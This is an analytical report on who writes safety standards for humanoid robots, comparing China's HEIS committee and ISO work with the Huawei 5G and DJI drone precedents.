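The public record of accidents with humanoids is thin and consists largely of videos. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* mentions one of a humanoid "having a meltdown" when discussing the uncontrolled movement that faulty motors or sensors can cause. In another case from 2025, a Unitree H1 belonging to REK, an American company that stages robot fights, thrashed about while hanging from its stand. Its owners said they had run a whole-body controller while the robot's feet were off the ground, so the software kept trying to balance it.

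In a November 2025 lawsuit, Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, claimed that the company's humanoids were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure AI called the allegations false and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If he is right, the fault lay in force and speed limits, which are the robot maker's job, though Figure AI also develops its own models.

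Agility blames companies that haven't made safety a priority for incidents in which demonstration robots bump into or strike people. It competes with those companies, and it doesn't name them or say what caused the incidents. Perlo and colleagues cite reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots were introduced, but those reports cover factories and warehouses in general.

The reported causes of incidents involving humanoids are almost always in the hardware or the motion control. That supports the makers' case, but it may only reflect what humanoids do at present. Few of them take open-ended requests from strangers, so there have been few opportunities for errors such as handing someone the wrong jug.

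### Who can write a rule for each hazard

| Hazard | What can prevent it | What is left if that fails | Who can write the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision and crushing | Speed and force limits | Padding, low weight, distance | Maker, within ISO's limits |
| Fall | Balance controller and planned stop | Barriers | Maker, until ISO finishes its standard |
| Battery fire | Battery electronics | Construction of the pack | Maker and battery supplier |
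| Loss of connection | Fallback software on the robot | Barriers | Maker |
| Misread instruction | Model | Speed and force limits, stop button | Model developer, or a buyer who writes the model's instructions |
| Unsafe use of objects | Model | Locked cupboards, watchful people | Model developer and buyer |

By this count the makers have the stronger claim today, because they control four of the six hazards, including the ones behind nearly all the known incidents. But a maker that controls a hazard isn't necessarily free to set the rule for it. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, for example, the contact limits began with the German accident insurers' research institute, not with makers or developers.

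The model developers control fewer hazards than the makers, but they have more freedom to set their own rules, because no outside body has yet set a limit on how often a robot may make a mistake such as passing someone the wrong jug. Their share of the hazards will also grow as robots move from performing on stage to working in kitchens. The makers have similar freedom over falls, because there is no agreed limit, the relevant knowledge is in their own balancing software, and the standard that will settle the matter is still a draft.

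## Whether the largest producers write the standards: telecom equipment and humanoid robots

The ISO draft on balancing robots will probably rely on whoever brings the best data about falls, and the companies with the most humanoids should have the most data. Telecom offers a precedent. In 5G mobile networks, which operators began installing in 2019, one Chinese company was both the largest equipment supplier and the largest contributor to the standards. Several governments then barred its equipment, so the case also gives some idea of how much influence over the standards a supplier keeps after it loses customers.

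### How Huawei got its say in 5G

The research firm Dell'Oro Group estimated that Huawei took about 36% of world revenue from 5G radio equipment in the first quarter of 2020, compared with about 25% for Sweden's Ericsson and 16% for Finland's Nokia. Much of Huawei's share came from China, which was building 5G networks faster than any other country.

The technical rules for 5G come from 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organizations from Europe, Asia and North America. Companies take part directly instead of through national committees. Their engineers submit written proposals, called contributions, to a working group, which compares competing proposals and looks for consensus. Formal votes, which need 71% in favor, are rare. Any member can submit a good idea, but a company that sends dozens of engineers can also answer every objection, run new simulations between sessions and have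 someone in the room late on the last evening, when the group settles the wording.

IPlytics, a German patent-data company, counted over 19,000 Huawei contributions to 5G standards by January 2020 and about 15,000 from Ericsson. The count includes small corrections and proposals that were never adopted, so it measures effort better than success. Huawei also held a leadership position. In 2019 3GPP's members elected Georg Mayer, a Huawei employee, to chair the group responsible for the overall system, including its security.

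Huawei still didn't get everything it wanted. Mobile signals carry extra bits that let the receiver repair errors, and in 2016 3GPP had to choose a method of doing this for 5G. Huawei backed polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Turkey, had published in 2009. The American chip company Qualcomm backed an older method called LDPC. 3GPP chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for the short control messages, the less valuable of the two. Chinese companies evidently didn't always vote together. Lenovo had supported LDPC at one stage, and Chinese internet users called it unpatriotic when they found out in 2018.

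Companies can also earn money from patents on the technology they contribute to a standard. A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can build a compliant product without using the invention. Owners declare their own patents essential, and 3GPP doesn't check the claims. IPlytics put Huawei's share of declared 5G patent families at about 15% in 2021, the largest of any company. The patent analysts GreyB and Amplified examined declared families in 2020 and judged only about a quarter to be essential, though Huawei still ranked first.

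Huawei announced in 2021 that it would charge up to $2.50 for each 5G phone that used its patents. Patents essential to a standard bring in revenue and help their owner bargain with rivals, but the owner has to offer licences on fair terms, so Huawei can't use them to dictate how an Ericsson base station behaves. Huawei could influence that behavior only until 3GPP, the standards body, agreed on the text of the standard.

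### What the bans changed

The FCC put Huawei on its first Covered List in March 2021. At first the listing only stopped carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment, but in November 2022 the FCC also banned new authorizations of it. The big American carriers had mostly never bought Huawei equipment. Small rural carriers had bought it because it was cheap, and they had to remove it at a cost the FCC estimated at about $5 billion.

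European countries decided separately whether to restrict Huawei. In July 2020 Britain told its operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. By June 2023 ten of the EU's 27 members had restricted or excluded suppliers they considered high-risk. Germany depended on Huawei more than most. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated that Huawei supplied 59% of the country's 5G radio network in 2022. In 2024 the German government agreed with operators that they would remove Huawei from the core of their networks by the end of 2026 and stop using its antenna-management software by the end of 2029, but could keep the antennas.

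Huawei lost sales in rich countries, but its total share hardly moved because Chinese operators kept buying. The research firm Omdia still ranked it first in 2023, with about 31% of the market for radio networks of all generations. Huawei's contributions also stayed in the 5G standard. Sweden banned the company from its 5G networks in 2020, but Ericsson's base stations there still send control messages with polar codes, which Huawei had backed for the standard.

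The United States had to loosen its own restrictions on Huawei so that Americans could keep working on standards with the company. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which forbids companies to supply a listed firm with American technology without a licence. Explaining a radio design to a room that includes Huawei engineers can count as supplying technology. Company lawyers couldn't say whether a remark in a standards meeting broke the law, so some American engineers held back while Huawei's kept talking. In June 2020, even as the United States was closing its market to Huawei, the department issued a rule that let companies share less sensitive technology with it, without a licence, in order to develop or revise a standard. The department extended the permission to other listed organizations in 2022.

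The American listing of foreign humanoids could end the same way. It keeps new Chinese robots out, but it doesn't remove Chinese engineers from ISO, and an American robot built to an ISO standard would follow any requirements they had added to it.

### Security rules written by the buyer

3GPP standards specify how equipment must communicate, but they barely cover the quality of a supplier's software. Britain wanted to check Huawei's software before it let the company into its networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014, a board led by British intelligence officials oversaw the work.

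The staff read Huawei's source code and tried to confirm that the software in British networks was built from it. For years they couldn't, because Huawei's build process didn't reliably turn the same code into the same program. In 2019 the board reported that one product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. An engineer fixing a flaw in OpenSSL had to find every affected copy. The board attributed these problems to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better practices, but the board's later reports still offered only limited assurance.

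This rule had one author and applied to one company. It could have had more effect abroad than a normal national rule, because Huawei sells much the same software everywhere. Cleaner code written for Britain would also have reached countries such as Kenya. The weak results suggest that even a determined buyer with expert staff and full access to the code finds it hard to change how a large supplier works.

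The evaluation centre didn't decide Huawei's future in Britain either. In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American tools. Britain's cybersecurity agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for products built with the replacement chips, and the government announced its ban in July.

A buyer of humanoid robots could copy the Banbury model by demanding to read the balance controller's code and rebuild it independently. Britain could make that demand because Huawei badly wanted British telecom operators as customers. A hospital that buys five robots has no such leverage over Unitree, so the demand would have to come from a government or a very large employer.

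### Why organized countries do better at ISO

Huawei could gain a lot of influence in 3GPP on its own because companies are members there. At ISO, a company first has to persuade its own national committee. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied how this affects the outcome in *The New Global Rulers* (2011).

A company whose practice becomes the international standard carries on as before, while its rivals have to redesign products and retrain staff. Every company therefore wants to shape the text early, while it is still easy to change. It helps to hear about a proposal in time and to come to the meeting with a position that the rest of the company's country supports.

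In most European countries, a single national body, such as DIN in Germany, tells companies about ISO's work and presents their agreed position to ISO. The United States has more than 200 accredited standards organizations, many of them competing, and the national member, ANSI, has little authority over them. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies and found that American ones had less success with international product standards than their technical strength would suggest. Americans did much better in financial reporting, where a single American body writes the rules. This comparison is the best evidence in the book because it involves two areas within the same country that organize standard-setting differently.

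If this theory is right, a country that builds few humanoids can have more say over their safety standards than the country that builds most of them. Its survey predates China's rise in standard-setting, so applying the theory to China is guesswork. Influence in the theory depends on good information as well as unity, and a committee run by a ministry may settle on a national position quickly but hear less from companies that disagree with it.

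Americans lead ISO's work on balancing robots, which seems to contradict the theory. But robotics is an organized part of American industry. One trade association, A3, publishes the national standard for industrial robot safety and runs the American delegation to ISO's robotics committee, so an engineer at Agility Robotics who wants to influence ISO knows to contact A3.

### Who sits on HEIS

China's industry ministry announced HEIS, its standards committee for humanoid robots, in November 2025, and the committee started work in December. Cheung (2025), in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, counts 65 members under the ministry's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng. The deputy directors include the founders of Unitree and AgiBot and the heads of two state-backed humanoid centers, in Shanghai and Beijing. Huawei and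 its rival ZTE, which learned standard-setting in 5G, also have seats. Cheung notes that their robotics work so far concerns the networks that connect robots.

Cheung's main point is that military needs will probably shape the standards, for example through secure communications and resistance to jamming. He infers this from the members' affiliations. One comes from an institute of the state electronics group CETC, which supplies the Chinese military, and three come from universities with long histories of weapons research. Others represent cryptography and industrial security bodies. He also infers that Chinese encryption requirements could make the robots hard to connect with foreign systems.

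The membership is public, but the inference that the committee has a military purpose is less certain. The defence universities also have some of China's best civilian robotics laboratories, so it would be odd to leave them out of a committee on humanoids. The standards issued so far neither confirm nor rule out a military purpose. Even without proof, foreign governments may hesitate to adopt the committee's standards, which could limit their use abroad, whatever their quality.

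In February 2026 the committee published its standard system, which over 120 research institutions, companies and industry users had drafted, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). It has six parts. 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) describes them:

- Basic standards cover general matters that apply to every robot.
- Brain-like and intelligent computing covers data and the training and deployment of models.
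- Limbs and components covers torsos, arms, legs, dexterous hands, and the modules for movement, sensing and communication.
- Whole machines and systems covers putting hardware and software together.
- Application covers how makers and users develop, run and maintain robots in particular settings.
- Safety and ethics applies across the other five, for the robot's whole life.

ISO's robot safety groups mostly write standards for the machine, and American developers mostly write their own rules for the model. HEIS claims both the machine and the model. A country that wanted to regulate how a robot decides and how hard it pushes would find that easier with one committee than with two industries that seldom meet.

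The draft plan that the ministry opened for comment on 25 August builds on these six areas. eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028* (2026) lists the plan's safety topics, which include physical safety, cybersecurity, the safety of models and algorithms, and the robot's behavior. The drafters would need to complete three or four standards a month to finish 100 key standards by the end of 2028. ISO took about eight years to revise its industrial robot standard.

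Yin Chengxin, who handles planning for the HEIS secretariat, told 杨 (2026) of the newspaper China Electronics News that drafters should work alongside companies while they build prototypes, so that a robot already meets the standard when mass production starts. This would turn the makers' engineering choices into standards almost as soon as they make them. It would also favor the companies whose prototypes the drafters work with, and a 65-member committee can't include all 140 Chinese makers.

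Yin also said companies voluntarily adopt a standard when it solves a problem they have, they can carry it out, and it makes them more efficient. A common connector for arms meets all three conditions. A limit on walking speed near people slows the robot down, so a company that follows it voluntarily gives up output. The committee seems to know this, since Yin said it was researching several mandatory safety standards.

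### What a Chinese maker has to obey

Chinese law bans making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory national standard, but compliance with recommended national standards is voluntary. The founding plan for HEIS, published by the industry ministry (工业和信息化部), limits the committee's own remit to industry standards, which are also normally recommended.

| Chinese document | Date | Force |
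|---|---|---|
| HEIS standard system | February 2026 | Framework for standards still to come |
| Test method for embodied AI | In force since June 2026 | Voluntary |
| Draft plan for 100 key standards | August 2026 | Draft target |
| Six national humanoid standards | In force from April 2027 | Voluntary |
| Ethics guidelines for intelligent robots | November 2026 | Guidance for developers |
| Nine mandatory humanoid standards | Proposed in December 2026 | Binding once issued |

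No mandatory national standard written for humanoids is yet in force in China, though general product safety law applies to them. News reports can obscure this. Robotics and Automation News, for example, describes the February system as mandating emergency stops and force limits, when it mainly sets out which standards the drafters will write.

The six national standards are the most specific. *北京日报's 从“各说各话”到“同尺可比” (2026)*, a Beijing Daily interview with E Lei, whose innovation center led the drafting of the part on movement, gives some of the numbers, including a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. The newspaper calls this limit a red line for safety but also a recommended maximum. Makers can exceed it, both because it is a recommendation and because the standard is voluntary.

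The number is sensible from an engineering standpoint. It is slightly above the 0.41 metres per second that ISO's contact guidance roughly implies for a full-sized humanoid. A robot that needs a full second to stop, as the G1 sometimes did in the Siemens work cell, would travel no more than half a metre at this speed before stopping.

Most of the other numbers measure competence. The robot must update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second and walk stably at a metre per second or more on a flat floor without a load. With one arm, it must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects and 85% of attempts to grasp soft or fragile ones. The grasping minimums do not cover the consequences of a failed grasp, and a care home would not consider an 85% success rate safe for serving drinks.

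E said a humanoid basically can't move, or moves awkwardly, below 200 updates a second. Any robot that can already walk across a stage would therefore pass. He also said the drafters reached their figures by talking to leading makers, start-ups and customers until the numbers converged. These limits should get near-universal compliance and change very little, because they describe what working robots already do. The exception is the speed limit near people, because a robot can walk well and still move faster than half a metre per second.

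Chinese makers took a large part in drafting the standards. Dobot, a Shenzhen company that makes collaborative robot arms and now humanoids, helped draft those on movement and on handling objects, according to 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026). The Beijing Daily reports that, according to the public notes to the part on planning and decisions, the drafters adopted no foreign standard because no comparable one exists.

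On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry published proposals for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including standards on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the public can comment until 9 December. The public is commenting on the plan to write these standards, so the limits that would matter most, such as a maximum force, may not be set for a long time.

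### The ethics guidelines of November 2026

Two days earlier, on 30 November, the science ministry had issued ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. The AI subcommittee of China's national science and technology ethics committee wrote them. 温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, summarizes their five principles as human well-being, safety under human supervision, privacy, fairness and accountability.

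The guidelines' requirements on human control are the closest to a safety rule. People must be able to take over from the robot, pause it, adjust it or stop its task. For robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory, developers must specify which decisions the robot may make alone and when a person has to confirm. They must also monitor whether the robot's learning makes supervision less effective. Supervisors of learning robots face this problem, and limiting the force in the joints doesn't solve it.

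A robot must also carry a prominent marker identifying it as one. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) adds that it may not imitate a human in ways that could cause people to mistake it for one. This rule matters less for a G1, which nobody would mistake for a person, than for lifelike androids or robots that speak to someone who can't see them well.

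For robots meant for children, old people or people with disabilities, developers must carry out a separate risk assessment and design against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. A companion robot must offer a way to end the relationship, and developers may not train it to maximize users' attachment to it or the time they spend with it.

That last requirement concerns the goals a model is trained for, which only its developer can change. A Chinese robot maker that puts an American or open-weight model in a companion robot didn't choose those goals and may not know them. If the science ministry enforced the requirement, Chinese makers would have a reason to prefer models whose developers could vouch for their training, and those developers would mostly be Chinese.

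It is unclear whether the ministry can enforce the robot guidelines. When the same subcommittee wrote guidelines on brain-computer interfaces in 2024, 科学技术部's *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》和《人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引》发布* (2024) offered them to researchers for reference. The robot guidelines look similar. They could gain force indirectly, because 科学技术部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023) makes ethics review compulsory for some research, including research with human participants. Those rules also require outside experts to conduct a second review of some highly autonomous systems used where health or safety is at risk. A panel reviewing a care robot will probably use the new guidelines as its checklist.

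The proposed standard on ethical design would go further, because products would have to meet it. According to 周 and 张, it would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is switched on, to ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact, and to have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. Makers would have to give every robot a permanent identity code, and anyone who scraps a robot would have to destroy its data for good. ISO's drafts on industrial robots have no equivalent, partly because factory workers rarely become attached to the machines.

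### Who leads the work at ISO and IEEE

ISO published its revised standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Roberta Nelson Shea, an American who works for the Danish arm maker Universal Robots, led the working group. The standard's contact limits came from German research, and A3 has since published the American version. China is by far the largest market for industrial robots, but its role in the standard has mostly been to adopt earlier versions. In 2018 it issued Chinese editions of ISO's guidance on contact between people and robot arms and of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots.

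A group led by Gurvinder Virk, a British robotics professor, wrote the first edition of ISO 13482, published in 2014, with heavy Japanese involvement. The revision extends the standard from personal care robots to all service robots. The American engineering consultancy Exponent has staff in that working group and in the one on balancing robots, and one of them also belongs to the American delegation. Consultancies like Exponent have a commercial reason to send people, because knowing a standard before anyone else brings in customers. Small makers, in China or elsewhere, may not be able to spare an engineer for several years of meetings.

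American companies and A3 lead the group on balancing robots. Humanoid Liability, a website about the legal risks of these machines, reports that they kept the word "humanoid" out of the title so that the standard would cover four-legged and other balancing robots too. That also means a maker can't avoid the standard by giving its robot wheels if the robot still needs active control to stay upright. ISO has a separate draft for mobile robots in factories, ISO 26058-1. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) describes that draft as covering robots that are stable when still, and the other as covering robots that have to keep balancing.

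IEEE's work is at an earlier stage. Its study group on humanoids, which Prather led, included more than 60 experts, according to Humanoid Liability, and has recommended what to standardize. People take part in such a group as individuals, so countries have no formal vote and a company's sales give it no formal weight. Prather works for ASTM, one of the standards bodies he wants to decide how to measure stability.

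China leads in a neighboring area, the performance of legged robots. Chinese experts led the drafting of the first international standard for these robots, which ISO published in the late summer of 2026. *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (李, 2026) reports that the tests include stairs, slopes and obstacles, and assess how well the robot perceives its surroundings and makes decisions during a task such as a search. Qiao Bo, who convenes the ISO study group on legged robots, told China's Economic Daily that each company had previously run its own tests and nobody could compare the results (经济日报, *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”*, 2026).

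Chinese experts wrote the international tests of how well a legged robot moves, while Americans lead the group deciding how it must avoid hurting people. Market share doesn't explain this split, because Chinese companies make most of the robots covered by both. Büthe and Mattli's account fits better, because A3 had been organizing American robot safety work for decades before HEIS existed.

China has other opportunities to shape standards. ISO has a new group on datasets for humanoid robots, which appears in the German catalogue as DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets*. Outside ISO, the Shanghai government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) announced in July that work had begun on worldwide guidelines, at a conference that China hosts. The guidelines will have worldwide effect only if foreign companies follow them.

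### Whether anyone abroad follows a Chinese robot standard

No foreign government, standards body or large buyer is known to have adopted a Chinese safety standard for humanoids. Few such standards exist so far, and the six national ones aren't yet in force even in China, so the lack of adoption reflects timing more than quality. The older Chinese scheme for grading a robot's intelligence has had longer to spread, but it still isn't recognized in the United States or Europe.

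The ISO standard for legged robots is the one most likely to extend Chinese influence abroad. ISO's members approved it, so foreign test laboratories can use it without appearing to follow Beijing. Qiao described it as already in daily use around the world, but the two uses that the Economic Daily names are both Chinese. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing took its scoring rules from the standard's test methods, and China's certification scheme for robots uses some of its measures. Foreign teams had to compete under those rules at the games, but that doesn't show that foreign markets have adopted the standard.

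This performance standard could still become part of safety rules. The working group on balancing robots still needs an agreed measure of stability, and the Chinese-led standard is a published international standard that covers how legged robots handle stairs and slopes. Drafters with a deadline might well refer to an existing ISO test before inventing another. If they did, robots in the United States would have to prove their stability with a Chinese-led test under a safety standard whose drafting Americans led.

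The Chinese team has applied for international patents on the standard's core test methods and equipment, according to the Economic Daily. Huawei's experience in 5G suggests that such patents bring licence fees and a stronger negotiating position, even in countries that refuse the patent holder's products. But they wouldn't give the team control over the pass mark, because whoever writes the safety requirement would choose it.

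Robotics and Automation News raises another route, mutual recognition agreements with countries in China's Belt and Road program, under which each side accepts the other's certificates. This would suit a country with many Chinese robots and no test laboratory of its own. No agreement covering humanoids has come to light so far. Any such agreement would show up in customs and labor inspection rules, so it should be easy to spot.

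The effect on machines is also small so far. The most visible change is that a 2026 Chinese specification gives every humanoid a permanent identity code, which it keeps from manufacture to scrapping (郭, *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*, 2026). In June 2026, HEIS led the launch of a platform to manage the codes (Beijing government, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, 2026). By August, more than 28,000 robots had a code, 杨 reports. Counterpoint's figures imply that makers shipped about 38,000 humanoids worldwide between the start of 2025 and the end of June 2026, so the codes may already cover well over half of them.

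An identification code lets an investigator trace a robot that has hurt someone to its maker, its repairs and perhaps its software version, though it doesn't make the robot itself safer. Yin says HEIS also plans a database of accidents. If the codes and the database work, China will have better evidence about rare faults than any other country, and its engineers could take it to ISO.

Research has been slow to take up standards, whoever writes them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concern physical safety, few deal with standards, and current work lags in applying the key ones.

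Even a mandatory Chinese standard wouldn't automatically apply to exported robots, because China's Standardization Law leaves the technical requirements for exported goods to the contract between seller and buyer. Once the mechanical safety standard takes effect, Unitree will have to meet it for every G1 it sells in China, but a G1 exported to Germany would have to meet it only if the buyer's contract required it.

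## Whether machines already in use become the rule: drones

A G1 exported to Germany may not be subject to the Chinese standard, but it still comes with Unitree's settings. If enough such robots are used abroad, those settings could become the local rule without any standard. Drones are a good test of this idea because one Chinese company, DJI of Shenzhen, has led the civilian market for about a decade and built safety functions into its drones before any law required them.

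Analysts credited DJI with more than two-thirds of the world's civilian drone market in 2017, according to DJI (2017). The research firm Skylogic put its share of world sales at 74% in 2018. Gizmodo's *DJI Stops Automatically Blocking Drone Flights Over Airports and Military Bases* gave an estimate of 90% for American hobby sales in January 2025, and Bode (2026), in *Drone ban*, put DJI and similar companies at 70%. These figures cover different markets, so they don't show a trend, but they show that one company has held about as large a share of the drone market as AgiBot and Unitree together now hold of the humanoid market.

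### A no-fly zone in the software

Geofencing software compares a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted places and stops the drone from flying into them. DJI (2025) says it introduced the feature in 2013, when few formal rules for drones existed.

In January 2015 a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds. Two days later Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington through a mandatory update. In its release note for the Phantom 2 series, DJI said the new zone would help owners comply with a flight restriction from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The FAA had already told pilots to stay out, and DJI's update built that restriction into its drones.

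In late 2015, DJI replaced this system with one that sorted places into three kinds (DJI, 2015). Near a wildlife reserve, the pilot only got a warning. Around an airport, the drone stayed grounded until the owner unlocked the area through an account verified by bank card or phone number. In Washington and other sensitive places, nobody could unlock the area. The Californian company AirMap supplied the map, which included temporary restrictions for wildfires and stadium games. DJI chose a five-mile radius around airports because it was a common recommendation, without checking whether it matched the law that applied to each pilot.

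DJI's forced geofencing changed machines more directly than any standard for humanoids has so far. DJI wrote the rule and applied it to its drones in every country where they flew. Other makers didn't have to follow it, and Autel, a smaller Chinese rival, advertised drones without forced geofencing.

DJI didn't want governments to make geofencing compulsory. In 2015 it argued that some people had permission to fly in almost every place worth fencing off. Brendan Schulman, the vice president who led the work on the new system, called strict geofencing "the wrong approach for this technology". No regulator required it in the following decade.

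On 13 January 2025 DJI turned its American no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones" and replaced its own map with the FAA's. The app now warns the pilot, who can fly on. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier, starting with countries that had published official maps in a suitable format. DJI said its map didn't always match the FAA's, and that pilots who got instant permission from the FAA still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request, which delayed police and rescue teams.

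Schulman, who had left the company by then, objected. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as citing "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. DJI said that Europe had seen no evidence of increased risk, but gave no figures. Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, said the system "was never going to stop a bad actor", according to DroneXL (2025). That is true but doesn't answer Schulman's objection, because the system mainly protected against careless pilots.

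In the best-known accident of that month, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The collision doesn't settle the argument, because it happened days before DJI removed the geofence, which had failed to prevent it. A temporary restriction reached the drone only if the pilot's app had downloaded it.

American authorities now rely on punishing pilots and stopping drones in the air. Holland & Knight (2026) describes penalties of up to $100,000 for entering restricted airspace and a new law that lets state and local authorities jam a drone's signal. In August 2025 a Texas congressman returned to the older idea of geofencing, proposing to make it compulsory around military bases, but only for DJI drones (Self, 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*).

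DJI used an app update to end a practice that most consumer drones had followed for over a decade. It held no hearing and needed nobody's approval. Owners had to accept the update, though, so a drone whose owner didn't presumably kept its old no-fly zones.

### Who shaped the digital licence plate

Remote identification lets people on the ground find out whose drone is overhead. In October 2017 DJI introduced AeroScope, which used the radio link between a drone and its controller to send out a registration or serial number along with the drone's position, altitude, speed and direction. DJI said police or airport staff with one of its receivers could pick up this information from as far as 5 kilometres away. The system did not use the internet, and the drones needed no new parts. Schulman said such a system could "head off restrictive regulations", which suggests why DJI, with two-thirds of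 the market, built one without being asked.

The FAA had begun working on its own rule and convened a committee of 74 people, including Schulman. According to Airscope's *Not Like This*, he said the committee's consensus was that drones should identify themselves by radio, with an internet connection as an optional alternative. The FAA's December 2019 proposal would instead have required most drones to do both, broadcasting their data and sending it over the internet to a private service. Airscope's *DJI Urges FAA To Reconsider Flawed Remote ID Rule* reproduces DJI's objection that operators should be able to choose and that the internet service would probably require a monthly fee.

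The final rule, the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), dropped the internet requirement and kept the broadcast requirement. A drone must transmit an identifier, its own position and speed, the position of the control station, the time and any emergency. The change helped cut the estimated net cost over ten years from $582 million to $227 million.

The losers included Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent. According to *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules* (Reichmann, 2021), Wing complained that the rule excluded a network method allowed by international standards, and that constant broadcasting would let strangers work out where customers lived and what they received. A trade group, the Small UAV Coalition, also wanted both methods allowed. DJI didn't get the choice it had asked for either, but lost little because its drones could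 already broadcast.

It is hard to say how much DJI influenced this decision. The FAA received about 53,000 comments, many from hobbyists, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed making drones connect to the internet. The FAA attributed its decision to public opposition and unforeseen technical problems. DJI's largest contribution may have been indirect, because many of the hobbyists who commented presumably flew its drones.

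Drones already in use affected the rule in one clear way. The FAA wrote that the existing fleet needed a way to comply, so it let owners attach a small broadcast module to an older drone. Pilots who use a module must keep the drone in sight.

The rule specifies what a drone must transmit but not the method. Anyone may propose a method, but the FAA has to accept it before makers can use it. In August 2022 the FAA accepted one from the standards body ASTM, in which drones send short messages over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi that an ordinary phone can receive. DJI had shown its own phone-based version in November 2019, according to a Reuters headline listed in *Remote Drone Identification*, a page kept by the American privacy organization EPIC. DJI later stopped making AeroScope. Local broadcast, which DJI had favored, became American law, but DJI's own receivers and message format did not.

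The Commerce Department restricted exports to DJI in 2020, as DroneXL (2023) notes, but the FAA still published its rule the following January. As with Huawei's polar codes in 5G, a government can exclude a company and still adopt an idea the company supported.

### Europe's class marks

In Europe the law came first and DJI adapted its drones to it. An EU regulation of March 2019 sorts drones into classes marked C0 to C6. A C1 drone must weigh less than 900 grams or hit a person's head with less than 80 joules. It must also stay below 19 metres per second, broadcast its identity and have "geo-awareness", a function that warns the pilot about restricted airspace. The mark is worth having because an unmarked drone over 250 grams must now generally stay 150 metres from built-up areas.

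DJI received the first C1 certificate, for its Mavic 3, in August 2022, over three years after the regulation and sixteen months before the marks became compulsory for new drones. The Mavic 3 had gone on sale the previous November at 895 grams, just under the C1 weight limit. Owners could get the mark for drones they already had by updating the software and attaching a label. The geo-awareness rule requires only a warning, and in January 2024 DJI's European drones began warning pilots instead of blocking flights.

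Makers also design drones to stay just under a rule's threshold. American hobbyists don't have to register a drone that weighs under 250 grams or have it broadcast its identity, and DJI sells several models at 249 grams. When Japan's threshold was 200 grams, DJI sold a 199-gram Mavic Mini there with a smaller battery. The drone that hit the firefighting plane in Los Angeles weighed under 250 grams. According to Engadget, it may not have been broadcasting its identity, and the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means.

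### A market that closed anyway

DJI's lead in drones didn't protect it from the security agencies. A defense act signed in December 2024 gave the agencies a year to review DJI and its rival Autel, and both companies would go on the FCC's Covered List automatically if the agencies didn't finish, DroneLife (2025) explains. The FCC went much further than the industry expected. On 22 December 2025 it put every foreign-made drone on the list, along with critical components such as motors, batteries and flight controllers, the law firm Wiley Rein (2025) reports. Most makers can escape the listing by moving production to the United States, but DJI and Autel can't, even if they license their designs to an American partner.

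The FCC has made several exceptions since:

- In January 2026 it exempted drones on the Pentagon's list of vetted models, and those made in the United States with more than 65% domestic components by cost. Goodwin's *FCC Updates Covered List Based On DoW National Security Determination* (2026) gives the end date as 1 January 2027, which the FCC has since moved to 2028.
- Other makers can apply for a conditional approval of up to a year if they submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States.
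- In June it exempted toy drones with little range, sensing or data storage, as Shepardson (2026), in *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*, reports.

The conditions concern cybersecurity, capability and place of manufacture. They don't ask whether a drone keeps away from airports.

People who already own a DJI drone may keep flying it, and shops could still sell models approved before the listing. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to end imports and sales of previously approved equipment from nine companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG (sUAS News, *FCC Drone Import & Marketing Ban*, 2026). *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026) describes a move against firms suspected of relabeling DJI's drones. A proposal in August would withdraw approval from DJI models with laser scanners, thermal cameras or spraying systems (Popa, *The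 FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, 2026).

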